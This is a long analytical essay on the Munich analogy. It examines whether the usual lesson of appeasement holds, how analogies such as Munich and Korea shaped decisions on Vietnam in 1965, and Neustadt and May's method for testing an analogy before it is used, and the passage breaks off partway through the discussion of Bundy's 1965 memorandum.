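# The Munich analogy and the hazards of reasoning from history

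## What happened at Munich in 1938, and is the usual lesson sound?

The Munich Agreement of 30 September 1938 gave Nazi Germany the Sudetenland, the Czechoslovak border region where most of the country's German speakers lived. Britain and France agreed to this in the hope of avoiding war, but eleven months later they were at war with Germany anyway. Politicians have since used "Munich" as shorthand for the lesson that concessions encourage an aggressor, so it is better to resist early than to fight the war that comes later. American presidents from Harry Truman to George W. Bush appealed to this lesson, and Jeffrey Record (2005), in *Appeasement Reconsidered*, a study for the US Army War College, traced its influence in nearly every major American use of force since 1945.

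Anyone who cites Munich in a new crisis is drawing a historical analogy, an inference that because a present case resembles a past case in some respects, it will resemble it in others. Critics of the Munich analogy often dispute the present case, arguing, for example, that Saddam Hussein was no Hitler. But people can get the past case wrong too. If resistance in 1938 would not have worked, the usual lesson is doubtful however closely the present case resembles Munich.

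Appeasement means making concessions to a hostile power in the hope of avoiding war. Record cites the historian Paul Kennedy's view that before Munich most people thought it constructive and honourable. Even Winston Churchill, its great opponent in the 1930s, said in 1950 that appeasement from a position of strength might be "the surest and only path to world peace".

### From the Rhineland to Poland

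The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany in 1919, barred German forces from the Rhineland, the part of Germany next to France. In March 1936 Hitler sent in a token force, with three battalions crossing the Rhine. He later admitted that he would have withdrawn if the French had advanced, but they did not. The French peacetime army was little more than a skeleton for a wartime one, and its chief, General Maurice Gamelin, said that none of its units could go onto a full war footing immediately. Record rates the episode a worse strategic disaster than Munich, because it gave France's allies in eastern Europe good reason to doubt that France would fight for them.

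Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. Hitler then turned to Czechoslovakia, a new state of about 6.5 million Czechs, 3 million Slovaks, 3.25 million Germans and smaller minorities. He used the complaints of the Sudeten Germans as a pretext, but he wanted the whole country. France had a treaty obligation to defend Czechoslovakia, and Britain had none. Neville Chamberlain, British prime minister since 1937, flew to Germany to negotiate. He was 69 and had never flown before. By late September Hitler was threatening to invade unless the Czechs handed over the Sudetenland immediately. On 27 September Chamberlain's envoy, Sir Horace Wilson, told Hitler that if France went to war for Czechoslovakia, Britain would feel obliged to support France.

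Hitler drew back and settled at Munich for the Sudetenland alone, in an agreement with Chamberlain, the French premier Édouard Daladier and the Italian dictator Benito Mussolini. *Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy* (Record, 1998) relates that the Czech representatives had to wait in their hotel rooms while the others decided. Crowds cheered Chamberlain in Munich and at home.

In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague, breaking Hitler's promise to make no more territorial demands. Britain and France gave Poland a guarantee they had no means of carrying out on the spot. Hitler signed a non-aggression pact with Stalin in August and invaded Poland on 1 September. Two days later Britain and France declared war.

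### What the appeasers had learned from 1914–18

Chamberlain and Daladier were themselves reasoning from history. The economist Gérard Roland (2026) reports in *The Mortal Danger of Appeasement* that France lost 1.4 million soldiers in the First World War and another 4.2 million were wounded, together about 70 per cent of those who fought at the front. Britain lost up to 880,000. British leaders concluded that another war between great powers would be a calamity no sane statesman would choose, and that the Versailles peace had been unjust, so Germany had real grievances that a sensible policy would remove. In Record's account, Chamberlain could not imagine that any European leader, even Hitler, would risk another such war.

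French generals also drew a tactical conclusion, that defence beats attack. They built the Maginot Line, a belt of fortifications facing Germany, and planned to wait behind it while the army mobilised. This saved French manpower, but France had also promised to help allies on Germany's far side, and its army could not do that from behind the fortifications.

Chamberlain's reasoning from the First World War was partly sound. The second war was a catastrophe, longer than the first, with perhaps 40 million more dead. But the analogy failed because he assumed that Hitler had drawn the same conclusion from the first war as he had.

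### Four claims inside the lesson

The lesson usually drawn from Munich combines at least four claims, though people who invoke it usually treat them as one: that the opponent's aims are unlimited, that concessions encourage him, that resistance would have deterred or beaten him, and that delay made the war worse. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Hitler's aims were effectively unlimited. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued after the war that Hitler was an ordinary German statesman who took opportunities as they arose, but Record considers that view thoroughly discredited. Hitler wanted the land between the Vistula and the Urals as farmland for a supposed master race. Other peoples already lived there, so his programme required war.

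Record's central argument in 2005 was that appeasement was a horrendous mistake, but that only hindsight makes this clear, since the people who made the decisions did not know that they were living in the run-up to a world war. Until the occupation of Prague, Hitler had demanded only territory with German inhabitants, and he could defend each demand by the principle of national self-determination, which the victors of 1918 had proclaimed. Hjalmar Schacht, who ran the German central bank, said after the war that no one in his circle had taken even the anti-Semitism seriously before Hitler came to power. If Hitler had died the day after the conference, Munich would probably be a footnote and "appeasement" a neutral word.

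The argument can go too far, because evidence of Hitler's aims was available at the time. He had set out his programme in *Mein Kampf* in the 1920s and kept talking about Germany's racial destiny in the east once he was in office. Churchill understood what sort of regime it was. Hindsight adds the knowledge that the evidence deserved to be believed.

The claim that aggressors have unlimited aims is false as a generalization. Record's counterexample is Britain's treatment of the United States between 1896 and 1903. Britain accepted American dominance in the western hemisphere, sent a border dispute between British Guiana and Venezuela to arbitration, agreed to an American canal across Central America and settled the Alaskan frontier in Washington's favour. None of these concessions touched a vital British interest, and together they turned a possible enemy into an ally. The political scientist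 Stephen Rock, whom Record follows here, concludes that appeasement suits an opponent who wants something specific more than a fight, and whose demands the other side can safely meet. Hitler met neither condition, but many governments do.

Munich affected Hitler's timing and boldness, but it did not give him his goals, which were years older. On the eve of the attack on Poland, he told his generals, "Our enemies are worms. I saw them at Munich." He did not believe that Britain and France would fight, and their record since 1936 gave him grounds. He also resented the agreement, complaining that Chamberlain had spoiled his entry into Prague. His biographer Ian Kershaw interprets his conduct in the Polish crisis as a reaction to what he felt as a personal defeat. Contempt and resentment both inclined him to take a bigger risk in 1939.

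The claim that resistance would have worked is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had someone acted differently, so archives cannot settle it. In *Beware of Munich*, Yuen Foong Khong (2021), a political scientist best known for a book on the analogies behind the Vietnam War, treats this as central to the analogy's appeal. He points out that the lesson depends on an unproven assumption that a more resolute Britain would have stopped Hitler and avoided the war. A policymaker who cites Munich can therefore assume the outcome he prefers, in which force works.

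The claim that resisting Hitler in 1938 would have succeeded is unproven, but some versions of it are better than others. Resistance might have deterred him, provoked his own generals to remove him, or led to his defeat in war.

A threat did deter Hitler once. Wilson's message of 27 September appears to have kept him from invading, and according to one of his adjutants, Hitler told Hermann Göring that at the last moment he had thought the British fleet would shoot. Record nonetheless calls him "undeterrable". Germany was still rearming in 1938, and Hitler was planning for a general war by 1943–45, so a threat could postpone the war but not prevent it. If that is right, the lesson of Munich has a central problem, because the more firmly one believes that Hitler's aims were unlimited, the less reason there is to think that firmness would have kept the peace. Churchill said in 1946 that the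 war could have been prevented without firing a single shot, but Record calls this wishful thinking.

Germany's generals thought the country unready for war, expected no quick win over the Czechs and worried that France would attack through the weakly fortified Rhineland. Ludwig Beck, chief of the army general staff, his successor Franz Halder and the intelligence chief Wilhelm Canaris discussed a coup if Hitler went ahead. In August 1938 German officers and diplomats secretly sent envoys to London, one of whom said that the army's leaders all opposed war but could not stop it without encouragement from outside. Hitler then called off the invasion, which removed the occasion for a coup. It is very hard to estimate how likely the men who discussed a coup were to carry one out.

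Germany fielded 37 divisions during the crisis, five of them facing France, against 35 Czech divisions and five more of fortress troops. The Czechs would have been defending mountains and prepared positions. In an essay published by the International Churchill Society (2015), the military historian Williamson Murray adds that the Germans had only three armoured divisions, all with light tanks that were already obsolete.

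Record has read this evidence in two ways. In 1998 he thought that the Czechs, with British and French help, could probably have defeated an invasion. In 2005 he reported that most historians think Germany would have won, but with far heavier losses than it later took in Poland. The answer depends largely on how much Britain and France would have helped. The British chiefs of staff had advised in March 1938 that "we can do nothing to prevent the dog getting the bone", and that only a long war of attrition could make Germany give it up. French commanders had left their army in no position to attack.

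### Who gained from the extra year?

Scholars disagree most sharply about the remaining claim, that delay made the war worse. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, reject altogether the view that Chamberlain was naive. They distinguish three purposes that appeasement can serve: removing grievances for good, calming a lesser enemy to face a greater one, and buying time to rearm or find allies. They argue that Britain was mainly buying time. British leaders understood the Nazi threat and expected to have to fight eventually. They believed that the balance of power had already shifted towards Germany by 1936 and that British rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade.

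Record, by contrast, describes a Chamberlain who thought that Hitler's ambitions were limited and that concessions could satisfy them. British spending gives some support to each reading. The government had already moved money from bombers to fighters, which Britain needed in the air battles of 1940. But it waited until February 1939 to authorise a land force for the continent, and it planned to send just two divisions within three weeks of war breaking out and two more some weeks later. A government that was buying time for a war with Germany might have been expected to use more of that time to build up its army.

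Even if Ripsman and Levy are right about what British leaders intended, the bet could still have been bad, and Murray argues that it was. In the Churchill Society essay, he says that defenders of Munich tend to assume a war in 1938 would have gone like the campaigns of 1939 and 1940, except that Britain would have had fewer Spitfires. They leave out how much the balance changed in between. A year after Munich, Germany had six armoured divisions and the first of its medium tanks. The seizure of Czechoslovakia raised German arms production by 15 per cent, on Record's figures, and the disbanded Czech army left enough equipment for 20 new German divisions. Germany also gained $28.3 million in gold, according to HistoryNet's summary of Murray's 1984 book. By September 1939, Stalin had gone from a possible opponent of Germany to its partner.

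Britain also gained from the delay. By the outbreak of war, its factories were matching German aircraft output and radar covered most of the country. In 1938 the British public did not want to fight over the Sudetenland, and self-governing dominions such as Canada and Australia had no interest in doing so. After Germany occupied Prague in March 1939, the British public was ready for war.

The case for waiting rested partly on a mistake about German air power. On the eve of the conference, British intelligence credited Germany with 1,963 combat-ready fighters, bombers and dive bombers, when it had 1,194. Ministers feared a knock-out blow against London from an air force that the Germans had built mainly to support their army. The material evidence supports Murray's view that Germany gained more from the year's delay than its enemies did. It is much less certain that Britain and France would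 have exploited German weakness in 1938, given that the French army meant to stay behind its fortifications.

A defensible lesson of Munich is therefore narrower than the familiar one. It was probably better to fight Hitler in 1938, because he was going to fight in any case and stood to gain more from delay. This supports an earlier war, but it doesn't show that firmness would have kept the peace. It also depends on two facts, Hitler's intentions and the direction of the military balance, that leaders in London either did not know or had wrong.

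### The quarrel over Ukraine in 2026

The comparison is in daily use again, over President Trump's dealings with Vladimir Putin and Russia's war on Ukraine. The American commentator Charlie Sykes (2026), in *Trump*, calls the president the "Appeaser-in-Chief". Some of the similarities are concrete. Engelsberg Ideas' *Nothing is worse than an inconclusive peace* points out that the Czechs had no part in the Munich talks, and that Trump planned to meet Putin in Saudi Arabia without Ukraine's president.

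Roland, writing in October 2026, uses the 1930s to argue that democracies have a built-in tendency to appease. Voters will fight for their own country but not readily for someone else's, and politicians who answer to them would rather be certain of avoiding war today than reduce the risk of a worse one later. Aggressors take this for weakness and push further. Roland accepts that counterfactual history is difficult. He sees the appeasement of the 1930s as a symptom of how democracies work, rather than a policy error that later generations can learn to avoid, and he thinks the same tendency has reappeared since Russia first attacked Ukraine in 2014.

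The historian Phillips O'Brien (2026), in *No This Is Not Yalta Mark II Nor Appeasement Mark II*, rejects the comparison with appeasement as too kind to Trump. Writing in November, after Trump met Putin and China's Xi Jinping at Shenzhen, he says that it misunderstands the 1930s and makes present policy look "more benign" than it is, because Trump is trying to help Putin. He also rejects a parallel with Yalta, the 1945 conference at which Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin discussed the shape of postwar Europe. Katz (2026), in *Why ‘Yalta 2’ Is Exactly the Right Analogy for a Trump-Putin-Xi Summit*, had defended that parallel days earlier, arguing that Putin might again find an American president indifferent to eastern Europe.

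National Post's *Don't compare Trump with WWII's Chamberlain* (2025) made the same distinction as O'Brien a year earlier. The columnist wrote that Chamberlain undoubtedly opposed Hitler's ambitions, but would not say that Trump undoubtedly opposed Putin's. The administration's defenders dislike the analogy for the opposite reason. When critics likened Trump's 2025 summit with Putin in Anchorage to Munich, Wess Mitchell (2025), in *How to Understand Trump’s Russia Strategy*, called the comparison "bad history and poor analysis" and denied that the meeting had been a capitulation.

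O'Brien and Roland disagree less than their titles suggest. Appeasement is by definition motivated by the hope of avoiding war with a hostile power. If O'Brien is right about Trump's motive, the word does not apply, however much the concessions resemble those of 1938. Roland is concerned with how concessions affect the aggressor, and that effect could be the same whatever the motive. His warning depends on how far Putin means to go, and he makes only conditional claims about that. If Russia wins, which he thinks unlikely, Putin will feel encouraged to attack Moldova or Georgia, and may even test NATO's unity in the Baltic states.

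## Do historical analogies change decisions, and why are poor ones chosen?

People on opposite sides of the quarrel over Ukraine cite the 1930s, but that does not show that the 1930s changed anyone's mind. A leader can reason from a past case to a policy, or can choose the policy first and then look for a past case to defend it. In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), the American historian Ernest May argued that beliefs about what history teaches often influence the people who make foreign policy. He also argued that they usually use history badly, seizing on the first parallel that comes to mind without looking for others or asking how it might mislead them. His third thesis was that policymakers could use history better if they took the trouble.

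May's cases ran from the 1940s to Vietnam. He argued that American officials planning for the end of the Second World War were trying to avoid the mistakes of 1919, and that within a few years they were treating Stalin as a second Hitler. The book came out in the year the United States left Vietnam in defeat, which might explain the gloomy tone that RealClearWorld's *What If We Are Wrong?* (2021) remarks on.

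### Why some events come to mind first

If policymakers take the first parallel that occurs to them, it matters a good deal which events come to mind first. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people learn most from events they lived through, especially early in their adult lives, and from events that had large consequences for them or their country. A major war meets all of these conditions for a whole generation. But these conditions have little to do with whether an event is a good guide to the problem at hand.

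The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) names personal experience and second-hand memory as by far the most common sources of analogies. Lyndon Johnson, who took the United States into full-scale war in Vietnam, was 30 at the time of Munich and in his second year in Congress. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had been in charge of Asian policy at the State Department when China entered the Korean War in 1950. Study can widen the choice of past cases, but few officials have time for it. Mumford's *Parallels, prescience and the past* (2015) adds to Jervis's list events so notorious that every generation knows them, which helps explain why people still cite Munich when almost no one alive remembers it.

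Jervis also thought that people remember what happened better than why it happened. The outcome of a crisis is public and vivid, but its causes are hard to establish, and historians may never agree on them. So people credit whatever policy came before a success and blame whatever came before a disaster, without asking whether the outcome would have been the same anyway. They remember that war followed the concessions at Munich and forget that Hitler's aims predated them.

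### Khong's six tasks

May and Jervis explained why people choose poor analogies, but neither set out in detail how an analogy leads from a memory to a decision. Khong tried to do this in *Analogies at War* (1992), his book on the Vietnam decisions. He began with the form of the inference, in which people see that a present case shares one feature with a past case and expect it to share another. Someone who applied Munich to Vietnam reasoned that giving way to an aggressor had led to a world war and would do so again. If something else caused the earlier war, giving way again would be little reason to expect another.

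In Khong's framework, policymakers use an analogy for six tasks. They first define what kind of problem they have, then assess the stakes and look for a response. They also use the analogy to judge each option's chance of success, its morality and its dangers. Much of this depends on how they define the problem. An official who has accepted that North Vietnam is behaving like Nazi Germany hardly needs a separate argument that the stakes are high.

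In 1965 the government of South Vietnam was losing to the Viet Cong, communist insurgents supported by North Vietnam. Johnson approved sustained bombing of the North in February and a large increase in American ground troops in July, from about 75,000 to 125,000 immediately, with more to follow. His advisers argued from three past cases in particular: Munich; Korea, where American troops had saved the non-communist South from a northern invasion in 1950; and Dien Bien Phu, the fortified valley where Vietnamese communists defeated the French army in 1954 and so ended French rule. Someone reasoning from each case would have carried out the six tasks roughly as follows.

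| Task | Munich | Korea | Dien Bien Phu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the situation | Aggression by a dictatorship that will keep expanding | A communist North attacking a non-communist South | A foreign army fighting a nationalist movement |
| Set the stakes | The rest of the region, then a world war | The region, and the worth of American promises | Smaller than Washington supposed |
| Suggest a response | Use force early | Send American forces | Look for a way out |
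| Judge the chance of success | Good, because firmness would have stopped Hitler | Good, because the South survived | Poor, because France lost |
| Judge the morality | Abandoning a small country is shameful | Defending a victim of invasion is right | Doubtful, because many Vietnamese will see another colonial army |
| Warn of dangers | Giving in brings a bigger war | Going too far brings in China | A long war ending in humiliation |

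### How the argument went in 1965

While Johnson was deliberating, he scribbled to himself, "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." His old friend Mike Mansfield, the Senate Democratic leader, repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich, but Khong reports that the warnings had no effect.

George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, attacked the comparison with Korea in a long memorandum of October 1964, listing how the two wars differed. The United States had fought in Korea under a United Nations mandate and with many allies, but had neither in Vietnam. South Korea had a stable government in 1950, while governments in Saigon kept falling. The Korean War began when some 100,000 troops crossed a recognised border, but the fighting in South Vietnam had grown from an insurgency, with men and supplies filtering in from the North.

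Ball's preferred analogy was the French war in Vietnam. In June 1965 he pointed out that France had lost despite having 250,000 experienced soldiers in the field and a Vietnamese army of about 200,000 fighting beside them. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, denied in a memorandum that the United States was in France's position. When Ball repeated his case at a White House meeting on 21 July, Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, replied that staying out carried the greater risk of a third world war. "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" he asked.

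Khong's most original claim is that Korea explains Johnson's choices better than Munich does. The Munich analogy provides grounds for using force but no reason to use it sparingly, and if anything it favours a large, early blow. Johnson instead raised the bombing by stages and kept American troops out of North Vietnam. When he listed five courses of action for the National Security Council on 27 July, he rejected both withdrawal and the use of massive air power. He also declined to call up the reserves or declare an emergency.

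Korea fits this pattern because Americans drew two lessons from it. One was that intervention had saved the South. The other was that intervention could bring in China, which had sent in its army after General Douglas MacArthur's forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border in the autumn of 1950. The war had then gone on until 1953. On 22 July 1965 Johnson asked the army's chief of staff whether a big American build-up would bring in China or the Soviet Union. The general did not think so. "MacArthur didn't think they would come in either," Johnson said. An official who accepted both lessons would have wanted to fight, but to stop well short of anything that might provoke Beijing.

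This is good evidence, but other explanations are possible. China had a large army and bordered North Vietnam, so a president could have worried about it even without the Korean precedent. Johnson was also trying to get an expensive programme of social reforms through Congress, and calling up reserves would have started a public argument about the war. That could explain why he escalated quietly. It explains less well why he limited the bombing, since heavier bombing would not have required calling up reserves. The Korean precedent does seem to have influenced that decision.

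Korea was still a poor guide to Vietnam. The two countries looked alike on the surface, since each was Asian, divided into a communist North and a non-communist South, and close to China. Khong drew on psychological research to argue that people tend to match situations by such surface features, then fill gaps in their knowledge from the remembered case and discount evidence that does not fit it. American officials had large gaps in their knowledge of Vietnam, and neither the Munich nor the Korean analogy gave them a reason to learn more. Defense One (2018) recounts that they did not know of the enmity between Vietnam and China, which had fought more than a dozen wars since 39 CE, and failed to see that Ho Chi Minh, the North's communist leader, behaved mainly as a Vietnamese nationalist.

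### Reasons or excuses?

Sceptics think that accounts like Khong's mistake what leaders say for their motives. Record gives Munich a large role in his account of Vietnam, but he also holds that domestic politics drove Johnson as much as anything else did. Johnson feared that abandoning South Vietnam would bring a "soft-on-communism" backlash and destroy his presidency, which gave him a reason to fight whatever he thought about Munich.

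Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, tested the sceptical view by studying how members of Congress decided, in the Gulf crisis of 1991, whether to support a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Supporters of war could cite Munich, and opponents could cite Vietnam. If these analogies influenced decisions independently, they should help to explain members' choices beyond what ideology and party explain. Taylor and Rourke concluded that ideology and party determined the choices and that members mostly used the analogies afterwards, as justification. The Senate's vote to authorise force fits this conclusion, since 42 of the 44 Republicans voted in favour and 45 of the 55 Democrats who took part voted against.

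The finding counts against May's view, but Congress in 1991 was a poor place to look for the influence of analogies. Members were voting publicly for or against a policy the president had already framed, whereas Johnson and his advisers were working out which policies to consider. History may also partly shape people's ideology. If a senator became a hawk because of the lesson he drew from Munich, a study that attributes his vote to ideology will miss Munich's influence.

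Khong's main reply to the sceptics is that officials used analogies in private, where they had no public to win over. But Lodge's private remark about Munich could have been just a debating point, since he was trying to win an argument with Ball. Johnson's note is stronger evidence because he wrote it to himself, but it shows only that he thought about Vietnam in terms of Munich. He might have made the same choice without the analogy. Khong's argument about limited escalation is better. A president who merely wanted a respectable excuse for fighting could have used Munich to defend almost any level of force, but Korea helps to explain the level Johnson chose.

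Later administrations provide evidence for both sides. Mumford cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account of a National Security Council meeting the day after the 11 September 2001 attacks. President George W. Bush was frustrated that everyone was thinking about the 1991 Gulf War, which he considered the wrong analogy. He and his senior colleagues also had Vietnam in mind. Bush worried about losing touch with the public. His secretary of state, Colin Powell, felt that the new war lacked a coherent strategy, as Vietnam had. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, remembered the pauses in the bombing and did not want any more. These men were plainly reasoning from history in private, but Vietnam did not determine their conclusions, because each took a lesson that suited his existing concerns.

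A leader can also believe an analogy while using it to persuade others. In 1956 Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, wrote to President Eisenhower comparing Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal with Hitler's early moves. Eden wanted American support for an attack on Egypt, but he had been foreign secretary when Hitler marched into the Rhineland, and there is little reason to doubt that he meant the comparison. Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state in the late 1990s, lived through the consequences of Munich as a Czech child. A writer for the American Historical Association is "pretty sure" that she was sincere in most of her references to it.

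Even an analogy that a leader picks purely for show can affect policy, if it wins public support. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) ran three survey experiments in which 4,444 Americans read foreign policy scenarios where a president either did or did not use a historical analogy to justify a decision. On average, the share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher with the analogy. Other reasoned arguments, such as the advice of experts, worked just as well, while appeals to the president's gut feeling worked less well.

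### Gilovich's experiments

Archives cannot show what Johnson would have done if he had never heard of Munich. An experimenter can come closer to an answer by giving different people the same problem with different historical associations. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich did this in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), a report of three small studies.

Two of the studies were about American football. Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college coaches, who judged players for a living, to rate imaginary college players. Some descriptions contained an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position, and both groups rated the players in those descriptions higher.

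In the third study, Gilovich had 42 political science students read about an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small democracy, and recommend what the United States should do. The relevant facts were the same for everyone, but incidental details differed. In one version, which recalled the Second World War, refugees fled in railway boxcars, the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall, and the president came from New York, like Franklin Roosevelt. In the other, which recalled Vietnam, refugees fled in small boats, the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall, and the president came from Texas, like Johnson. Students who read the Second World War version recommended more forceful intervention. Yet the two groups did not differ in how similar they said the crisis was to either war, so the cues seem to have influenced the students without their noticing.

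This result is hard to reconcile with the view that analogies are only excuses. The students' politics could not easily explain the difference, because the experimenter chose the associations. But a sample of 42 is small, and undergraduates with nothing at stake may be easier to sway than a cabinet that has argued for months. The study shows that a trivial resemblance can shift a judgement about war and peace, but it does not measure how often this happens in government.

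### Do analogies usually mislead?

May thought that policymakers ordinarily use history badly, and Khong goes further, writing that analogies have generally tended to lead them astray. History & Policy (2016) cites two of the best-known examples, the influence of Munich on American policy in Vietnam and on British policy at Suez. But these cases are famous because they went wrong. A scholar who starts with disasters and looks for the reasoning behind them will find bad analogies, and will learn little about how often analogies do harm.

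Policymakers complain, according to FPRI (2016), that many scholars are far better at condemning officials for misusing history than at telling them how to use it well. Good uses may be easier to miss, because decisions that turn out well attract fewer inquiries and an analogy that helped may look in retrospect like ordinary good sense.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the usual example of history helping a leader make a decision. President Kennedy had read Barbara Tuchman's account of how the European powers went to war in 1914, and The Strategist describes its influence on his approach as well documented. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, told Kennedy that a blockade of Cuba would be almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich, but Kennedy chose the blockade and the crisis ended without a war. Other cases are harder to judge. In 1990 the first President Bush exaggerated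 by comparing Saddam Hussein to Hitler, but the war he then fought drove Iraq out of Kuwait within six weeks.

No one has counted how many decisions analogies have helped and how many they have harmed. A researcher would need a sample of decisions chosen without regard to how they turned out, including some in which no one mentioned history. The researcher would then have to judge what leaders would have done without the analogy and whether that would have been better. Leaders who gave up analogies might rely on ideology or instinct instead. So far, the evidence supports May's claim that policymakers often choose past cases carelessly, but it does not establish that they would decide better without analogies.

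The Vietnam debate included an analogy that would have helped. Ball's comparison with France was imperfect, since the United States was far richer and stronger, but it predicted the outcome more accurately than Munich or Korea did. He drew it from his own experience, much as Jervis would have expected. As a lawyer in the 1950s, Ball had worked for the French government and watched its officials talk themselves into one hopeful plan after another for winning in Indochina.

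## How can a historical analogy be tested before it is used?

George Ball chose a better past case than his colleagues did, largely because he had once worked for the French. Officials without that experience need some other way to check a comparison before they know how events will turn out. May had argued in 1973 that policymakers could use history better if they took the trouble, and in *Thinking in Time* (1986) he and Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had served on Truman's White House staff, tried to show them how. The two taught a Harvard course for legislators, ambassadors and military officers. According to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books, their students knew surprisingly little history but constantly used historical comparisons to support decisions they already thought right.

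### Neustadt and May's procedure

Neustadt and May proposed a way to check how well a past case fits the present one before drawing advice from it. Officials first list what they know about the present case, what is unclear and what they presume, meaning what they believe but do not know and are basing the decision on. Making these lists early helps to stop officials from filling gaps in their knowledge with a remembered case, as Johnson's advisers did with Korea.

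Officials then list the likenesses and differences between the present case and each past case anyone has brought up. The cases don't have to match perfectly. May thought an analogy could supply "criteria for a choice" without determining the choice, as Kritik Bakış's *Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History?* (2026) recalls. A difference can be as useful as a likeness if it shows officials what to find out next.

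The next step is to ask "What's the story?" instead of "What's the problem?", and to trace the issue back to its start. Neustadt and May took the question from Avram Goldberg, who ran a supermarket chain and found that managers explained their troubles better when he asked for the story. They use a 1979 crisis to show what happens when no one asks. Senator Richard Stone told President Carter of rumours that Soviet combat troops were in Cuba, and satellite photographs confirmed that Soviet units were there. Another senator, Frank Church, who faced a hard fight for re-election, publicly demanded their withdrawal. The administration argued about Moscow's intentions while support dwindled for SALT II, the arms treaty Carter had just signed. It then emerged that the troops had almost certainly been in Cuba since 1962. Kennedy had asked the Russians to remove them but let the matter drop when they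 balked. His secretaries of state and defence could have told Carter this, but no one had asked them.

Officials also put odds on each presumption, because vague words can hide disagreement. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair" chance of success. The officer who chose the word later said he had meant odds of about three to one against.

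Finally, they ask what new fact would change the decision. Neustadt and May called this Alexander's question, after Russell Alexander, a professor of public health. In March 1976, at a meeting of experts who feared that swine flu would repeat the epidemic of 1918, he asked what information would change their minds about preparing to immunise the whole country. President Ford announced a mass immunisation programme that month without saying what would make him stop it. The epidemic never came, but that summer his advisers could still tell him that one was possible, so he had no agreed reason to reconsider.

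### Truman and Korea, June 1950

Until North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, American policy was to stay out of any fighting there. The National Security Council, with Truman in the chair, had endorsed the Joint Chiefs' view that Korea was "of little strategic value". American Foreign Relations' *The Munich Analogy* attributes the complete reversal of this policy to parallels with the 1930s. In his memoirs Truman likened the communist attack to the earlier aggressions of Hitler, Mussolini and Japan, and none of his advisers questioned the comparison. If they had vetted it, their notes might have looked like this.

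| Step | Korea in June 1950 |
|---|---|
| Known | North Korean troops have crossed the border in force, and the South cannot stop them alone |
| Unclear | What Moscow intends, in Korea and elsewhere; what China will do |
| Presumed | Moscow is testing American will; if the South falls, more attacks will follow |
| Likenesses to the 1930s | A dictatorship has openly attacked a weaker neighbour, and an international body's authority is at stake |
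| Differences | The attacker is a small state with a powerful patron; both Korean governments claim the whole country; the Soviet Union has the atomic bomb |
| The story | The Americans and Soviets divided Korea in 1945, and American troops left in 1949 |
| Odds | How likely is it that Moscow planned this as a test? How likely is China to fight? |
| Alexander's question | What would make us limit our aims, or stop? |

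Truman's central presumption was shaky. The Wilson Quarterly describes him as convinced that the North Korean attack was a coordinated Communist test, and says that he and his advisers did not look for differences between Moscow and Pyongyang. In *U.S. Reaction to North Korean Aggression*, the political scientist Alexander George used newspapers and congressional hearings to reconstruct the American response. He found that uncertainty about Moscow's wider intentions influenced it. Soviet documents released since the Cold War show that the plan was North Korean. Kim Il Sung, the North's leader, had pressed for an invasion since soon after the state's founding in 1948, but Stalin did not agree until April 1950, mainly because he feared that the Americans would intervene.

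Those documents partly support Truman's analogy, even though he was wrong about whose idea the war was. Stalin was cautious when he expected resistance and agreed to the attack when he expected less. Vetting the analogy would therefore not have undermined the case for resisting the invasion.

It would also have raised the question of what resistance was meant to achieve. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, had failed to make Japan leave Manchuria or Italy leave Ethiopia. That failure was a reason to drive the invaders of South Korea back over the border, but not to conquer North Korea. By October 1950 the UN force had freed the South, yet Truman ordered General MacArthur to unify the country. Ellis (2026), in *The United States and the Causes of War*, notes that the force had by then achieved both the UN mandate and Washington's stated aims. China, which had warned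 that it would fight if the Americans approached its border, launched a major offensive in November and drove them back.

Neustadt and May read the case similarly. They supported Truman's decision to intervene, but thought he should have aimed only to restore the border, and that a list of similarities and differences might have dissuaded him from advancing into North Korea. That may be optimistic. Unification became a realistic option only after MacArthur's victories in September, so lists made in June would have helped only if someone had gone back to them. Truman also wanted to show his Republican critics that Democrats could roll back communism. And an official could have used the same history to argue for unification, since the Allies had ended Axis aggression by occupying Germany and Japan. Alexander's question would probably have helped more than the lists. If Truman's advisers had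 agreed in advance to stop if China warned them, they would have found it harder to explain the warning away.

Truman had another analogy in mind. "Korea is the Greece of the Far East," he told an aide. The New Statesman connects the remark with his anti-communist aid to Greece and Turkey in 1947. He had sent Greece money, arms and advisers, but no combat divisions. Writing out the likenesses and differences for both analogies would have shown that they supported different policies.

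### How Bundy's comparison went wrong

A careful comparison can also protect a decision from criticism. In late June 1965, Ball sent his colleagues a warning about Vietnam. Johnson was then close to raising American troop strength from 70,000 to more than 200,000, according to Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*. On 30 June, McGeorge Bundy sent the president a memorandum rejecting the comparison with France, *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (Bundy, 1965). In form, Bundy did much of what Neustadt and May would later recommend. He set out the political and military position in each case, with figures, and asked whether the analogy was useful.

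He concluded that the two situations were "not fundamentally analogous". France had been a colonial power seven years into a war against Vietnamese nationalism, with an unstable government and a divided public. The United States was helping a people under communist attack, and was politically strong and broadly united at home.

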